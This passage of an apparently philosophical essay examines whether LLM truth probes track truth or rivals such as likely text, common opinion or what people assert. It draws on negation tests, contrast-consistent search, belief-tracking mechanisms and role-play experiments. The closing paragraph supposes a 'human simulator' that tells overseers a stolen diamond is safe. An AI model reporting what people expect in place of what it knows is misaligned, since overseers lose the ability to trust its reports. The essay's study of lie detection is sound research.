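One way to check a truth probe is to add "not" to a statement, which should reverse the probe's output if it has learned to detect truth. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on each layer of Llama 3.1 8B using statements like "The city of Paris is in France". The probes classified these statements almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 got almost everything backward, and only probes from the middle layers got both kinds right.

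A formula from Bürger and colleagues (2024) helps to explain this. Let *τ* be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *s* be 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The activations for a statement are then roughly

*h* = *μ* + *τ* **t**<sub>G</sub> + *τs* **t**<sub>P</sub>

where *μ* is an average for statements of that type. The direction **t**<sub>G</sub> carries truth. The direction **t**<sub>P</sub> carries the product *τs*, which is 1 if the statement would be true with the "not" removed.

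| Statement | *τ* | *s* | *τs* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | 1 | −1 | −1 |

For plain statements, *τ* and *τs* are always equal, so a probe trained only on these could learn either. Poulis and colleagues found that in layer 7, **t**<sub>P</sub> accounted for about 38 percent of the variation related to truth and **t**<sub>G</sub> for about 10 percent. Their shares were level at layer 12, and **t**<sub>G</sub> was dominant by the middle of the network. Early layers therefore mostly record whether Paris and France go together, and later layers record whether the whole statement is correct.

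Levinstein and Herrmann first raised this problem in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, which tested probes from two earlier projects. They recount that one set of probes fell from over 80 percent accuracy on common facts to between 40 and 60 percent when they added negated statements, even though the probes had trained on other negated sentences. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested models with up to 70 billion parameters and proposed that the fault lay more in the language models than in the probes. According to Poulis and colleagues, that study found that truth directions carried over well to simple logical changes like negation, but less well to more varied questions. So negation does separate truth from mere association in a capable model, if researchers look in the right layers.

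Negation also helps separate truth from likely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", "France" is a more likely next word than "Australia", though it makes the statement false. Marks and Tegmark used cases like this in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). A probe they trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text was poor at telling true statements from false ones. They also computed a truth direction by subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. Adding this direction to the activations for a false statement tended to make the model label it true, and subtracting it from the activations for a true statement had the opposite effect.

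These interventions show that the model uses the direction when someone asks it to judge a statement, but not whether the direction represents *true* or *informed people say so*, because a model that reports informed opinion would change its label in the same way.

Arithmetic is a better place to look for a difference, because people have written down only a tiny fraction of all possible sums. Poulis and colleagues found that in layer 25, a probe trained on one-step calculations like "37 + 15 = 52" ranked true statements about cities above false ones 96 percent of the time. Correct sums and correct statements about cities seem to have little in common apart from being correct. Still, many short calculations appear in a model's training data, so the probe may be tracking what people assert. Probes did much worse on calculations with two or three steps, where copying is less plausible, and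 true and false calculations overlapped in the activations. The model may not have worked out these answers, in which case it had no belief for a probe to find. The direction that separated true statements from false ones also depended on the prompt. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement produced a truth direction almost at right angles to the old one.

### Searching for truth without labels

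All these probes learned from labels that people supplied, so they could only learn from claims that people can check. In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed a method that needs no labels, called *contrast-consistent search*. It relies on the fact that a claim and its negation cannot both be true or both be false. The researchers turn each question into a pair of statements. For example, *x*<sup>+</sup> might be "Is Paris the capital of France? Yes" and *x*<sup>−</sup> the same question followed by "No". They record the model's activations for both and subtract the average for each ending, so that a probe cannot simply detect the last word. They then train a probe *p*, whose output is between 0 and 1, to make this quantity as small as possible on average:

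*L* = [*p*(*x*<sup>+</sup>) − (1 − *p*(*x*<sup>−</sup>))]² + min(*p*(*x*<sup>+</sup>), *p*(*x*<sup>−</sup>))²

The first term is small when the two outputs add up to about 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its negation should. The second is small when at least one output is close to 0, which stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the loss is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, compared with 0² + 0.5² = 0.25 if it gives 0.5 to both.

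Even with a perfect probe, the researchers have to decide which end of the scale means "true", because swapping the probe's two outputs would leave the loss at 0.

Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that the loss leaves far more than this open. For any way of sorting questions into two groups, let *f* be 1 for questions in the first group and 0 for the rest, and suppose a probe outputs *p*(*x*<sup>+</sup>) = *f* and *p*(*x*<sup>−</sup>) = 1 − *f*. The first term of the loss is [*f* − (1 − (1 − *f*))]² = 0. The second is also 0, because one of the two outputs is always 0. So a probe for *any* such feature achieves a perfect score, including whether the correct answer is yes, whether most people would answer yes, and whether the question has an odd number of letters.

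Like the theorem about alignment maps, this result shows that a suitable function exists, not that a simple probe could compute it from a real model's activations. For example, a linear probe probably could not detect whether the number of letters is odd. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also ran experiments, including one in which they gave models film reviews and asked whether each was positive. After each review, they added a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The method had found the sentiment of the original reviews, but with Alice's opinion added, it mostly found what Alice thought. Adding one of two irrelevant words at random could mislead it similarly.

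Consistency therefore does little to separate truth from opinion. Questions that nobody has answered, like the one about the stars in the Milky Way, may rule out *people assert this*. But an interpreter can instead choose *people would be more likely to give this answer*, which applies to exactly one answer in every pair unless there is a tie.

### How models keep a character's belief apart from the facts

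Alice's opinion misled the method because the model had represented it. Two groups have since worked out how models keep track of what characters believe. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied stories in which two characters each fill a container without seeing what the other does. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Llama 3 70B answers "coffee" when asked what Carla believes is in the cup. When asked what she believes is in the bottle, it should answer that this is unknown.

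The model does this with a mechanism called a *lookback*. It marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind in the story. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for Carla and the cup. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, attention heads match the marks in the question to the stored ones and retrieve the mark for the second drink. A second lookback uses that mark to retrieve the word "coffee".

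To test this account, Prakash and colleagues ran the model on another story, in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. They copied activations from the end of that prompt into the end of the original one. Copying them after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", as we would expect if the model had already retrieved the word. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong in both stories. The account predicts this answer because the activations at that stage encode only "the first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer. These effects were consistent across 80 pairs of stories.

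If the story says that Carla can see Bob, the model adds another mark that links the two characters and uses it to look up what Bob did. The model then updates Carla's belief to include what she saw.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied how models handle beliefs that conflict with the facts, using prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found a small subspace that controlled answers about Anna's belief, but changing it moved answers about reality nearly as much. Across three model families, a subspace trained on one kind of answer had 87 to 95 percent of its usual effect on the other. They call this subspace a *value slot* because it holds a color without indicating whether that is the cup's real color or the one Anna believes it to be.

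The difference between belief and reality appears at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers. Steele and colleagues found two subspaces there, which they called *routers*: one selects the character's belief and the other selects reality. They copied the belief router's state from a prompt about another object in another color into the prompt about Anna and the cup. Every time, the model named the color that Anna believed the cup to be rather than the other object's color, so the copied state did not carry over the color itself. Using the reality router in place of the belief router, or the reverse, had at most a fifth of the effect.

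The model also uses these routers when nobody copies anything into them. When Steele and colleagues removed the matching router from OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy fell from 95.6 percent to 0 on questions about belief, and from 100 percent to 2.2 percent on questions about reality. Removing a random subspace of the same size made almost no difference. Testing removal as well is a much better check than copying alone, since it makes it unlikely that the copying only activated a dormant pathway.

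They also found that, in a version of Qwen with 7 billion parameters, a linear probe could identify from the color word alone, with perfect accuracy, whether it came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the one about reality. An interpreter who had only the probe might conclude that the model separates the two in the value slot, but the interventions show that the subspace that controls the answer does not separate them.

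### Whether the reality router shows what the model believes

These experiments are some evidence against the view that language models represent only what people say. A model that uses one mechanism for "Anna thinks" and another for "in fact" can evidently represent a claim as false even though someone believes it.

But the cup is fictional, and the model's only basis for calling it red is the prompt. An interpreter could therefore describe the reality router as selecting *what the narrator asserts*, since the narrator's assertions match the facts of the story in all of these prompts. Chalmers distinguishes supposition from belief, and a reader who accepts for the sake of a story that a cup is red is only supposing it. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether the states they found are beliefs.

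Steele and colleagues used only objects whose properties the prompt supplied. A more revealing prompt would have the narrator contradict a fact the model learned in training, such as "Anna believes Paris is in France. In reality Paris is in Italy." The reality router would be following the narrator if it selected Italy, whereas selecting France would mean it was drawing on the model's training, which is closer to a belief of the model's own.

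Models can also play a character instead of reading about one. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures such as Darwin. They compared false claims the figure would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible "aether", with false claims on similar topics that the figure would have rejected. On a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones, training the model on 300 answers in character moved the figure's mistaken beliefs only 0.05 toward true. When someone challenged these claims, the model defended them 14 percent of the time. The model could evidently assert what Darwin would have said even though its activations and its responses to challenges suggested that it still took many of these claims to be false.

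More intensive character training moved the mistaken beliefs by 0.124, and the model then defended them 62 percent of the time. Training on bad medical advice, which often makes models behave badly in other ways too, had a larger effect. In one model trained this way, false statements that denied or praised historical atrocities moved 0.28 toward true. Hardly any of the text that models learn from agrees with those statements. If the direction tracks what people assert, then training on bad medical advice must have changed the model's view of what people assert about history. A simpler explanation is that it changed what the model was prepared to accept.

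This direction also warrants caution. The historical figures' mistaken beliefs scored 0.43 after the lighter training, which had added only 0.05, so they must have begun more than a third of the way from false to true, perhaps because they sound plausible or appear in many old books. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes might track coherence or likelihood, but they reply that the direction separating claims a figure would have believed from claims the figure would have rejected was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction. However, most pairs of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so this shows only that the two are not the same.

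*Social Priors* (2026) fitted a truth direction to Qwen3-32B and applied it to 15 versions of the model that had been further trained on texts describing different "worlds", each with its own claims. In all 12 testable cases, negating the claims from a model's own world lowered their scores, and negating claims from the other worlds raised them. If the direction had merely responded to familiar wording, the negated claims from the model's own world should have kept their high scores. But the training texts asserted the claims, so the experiment cannot separate accepting a claim from keeping track of what those texts assert. The same is true of experiments that implant false facts by training a model on invented documents.

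### Which rivals remain, and whether truth is more natural

These tests do distinguish truth from several of its rivals. Capable models represent the difference between true statements and statements that are merely likely or whose words merely go together. They also carry information about truth where common opinion is wrong, and they can speak for a character without fully adopting the character's view of the facts. Truth is harder to separate from what a user expects, since probes for ordinary truth stop working when the user wants a lie or suggests an answer.

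The rival content *informed people would assert this if asked* agrees with truth on every case tried, because researchers can test a probe's accuracy only on statements with settled answers. To separate the two, they would need claims that informed people accepted when the model was trained but later found to be false. If the model's activations had already marked such a claim as false, it would be hard to say that they tracked informed opinion. But this could happen only if the model had correctly inferred something that its sources got wrong, and even then an interpreter could still say that the activations tracked what *better* informed people would assert.

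Lewis would ask which of the remaining contents is more natural. That is a different question from how natural truth is as a property of *sentences*, which are what a truth direction sorts. Truth may not be a very natural property of sentences. "37 + 15 = 52" and "Paris is in France" are both true, but for unrelated reasons. To define truth for a whole language without using the word "true", we would have to say what every word contributes to the sentences that contain it, as Evans's dictionary does for his small language. We could define *appears often in the training text* by counting strings of letters. If we measure naturalness by length of definition, that property might well be more natural than truth.

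The comparison gives a different result for the contents of single beliefs. The belief that Paris is the capital of France is about a city, not about truth or sentences. The contents *people assert that Paris is the capital of France* and *informed people would assert that Paris is the capital of France* both need longer definitions, because each contains the content of that belief and adds to it.

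Experiments can thus rule out the rivals that might be more natural than truth, because common strings of words are often false. The remaining rival fits the results because the interpreter has added a qualification each time a test separated a simpler version from the truth. Someone who accepts Lewis's constraint can clearly reject this rival as less natural than truth. Someone who doesn't accept it can still say that truth and the rival are merely different contents, and nothing in the activations would prove them wrong.

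This verdict does not protect against a human simulator. The simulator's answers agree with the truth in every case people can check, and its less natural content does not make training less likely to produce it. If it would still answer that the diamond is safe after a thief has taken it, the two attributions do not fit it equally well, so Lewis's preference for natural contents would give us no reason to credit it with a belief about the diamond. To find out what it is tracking, we would need a case in which people are wrong and someone can later open the vault.
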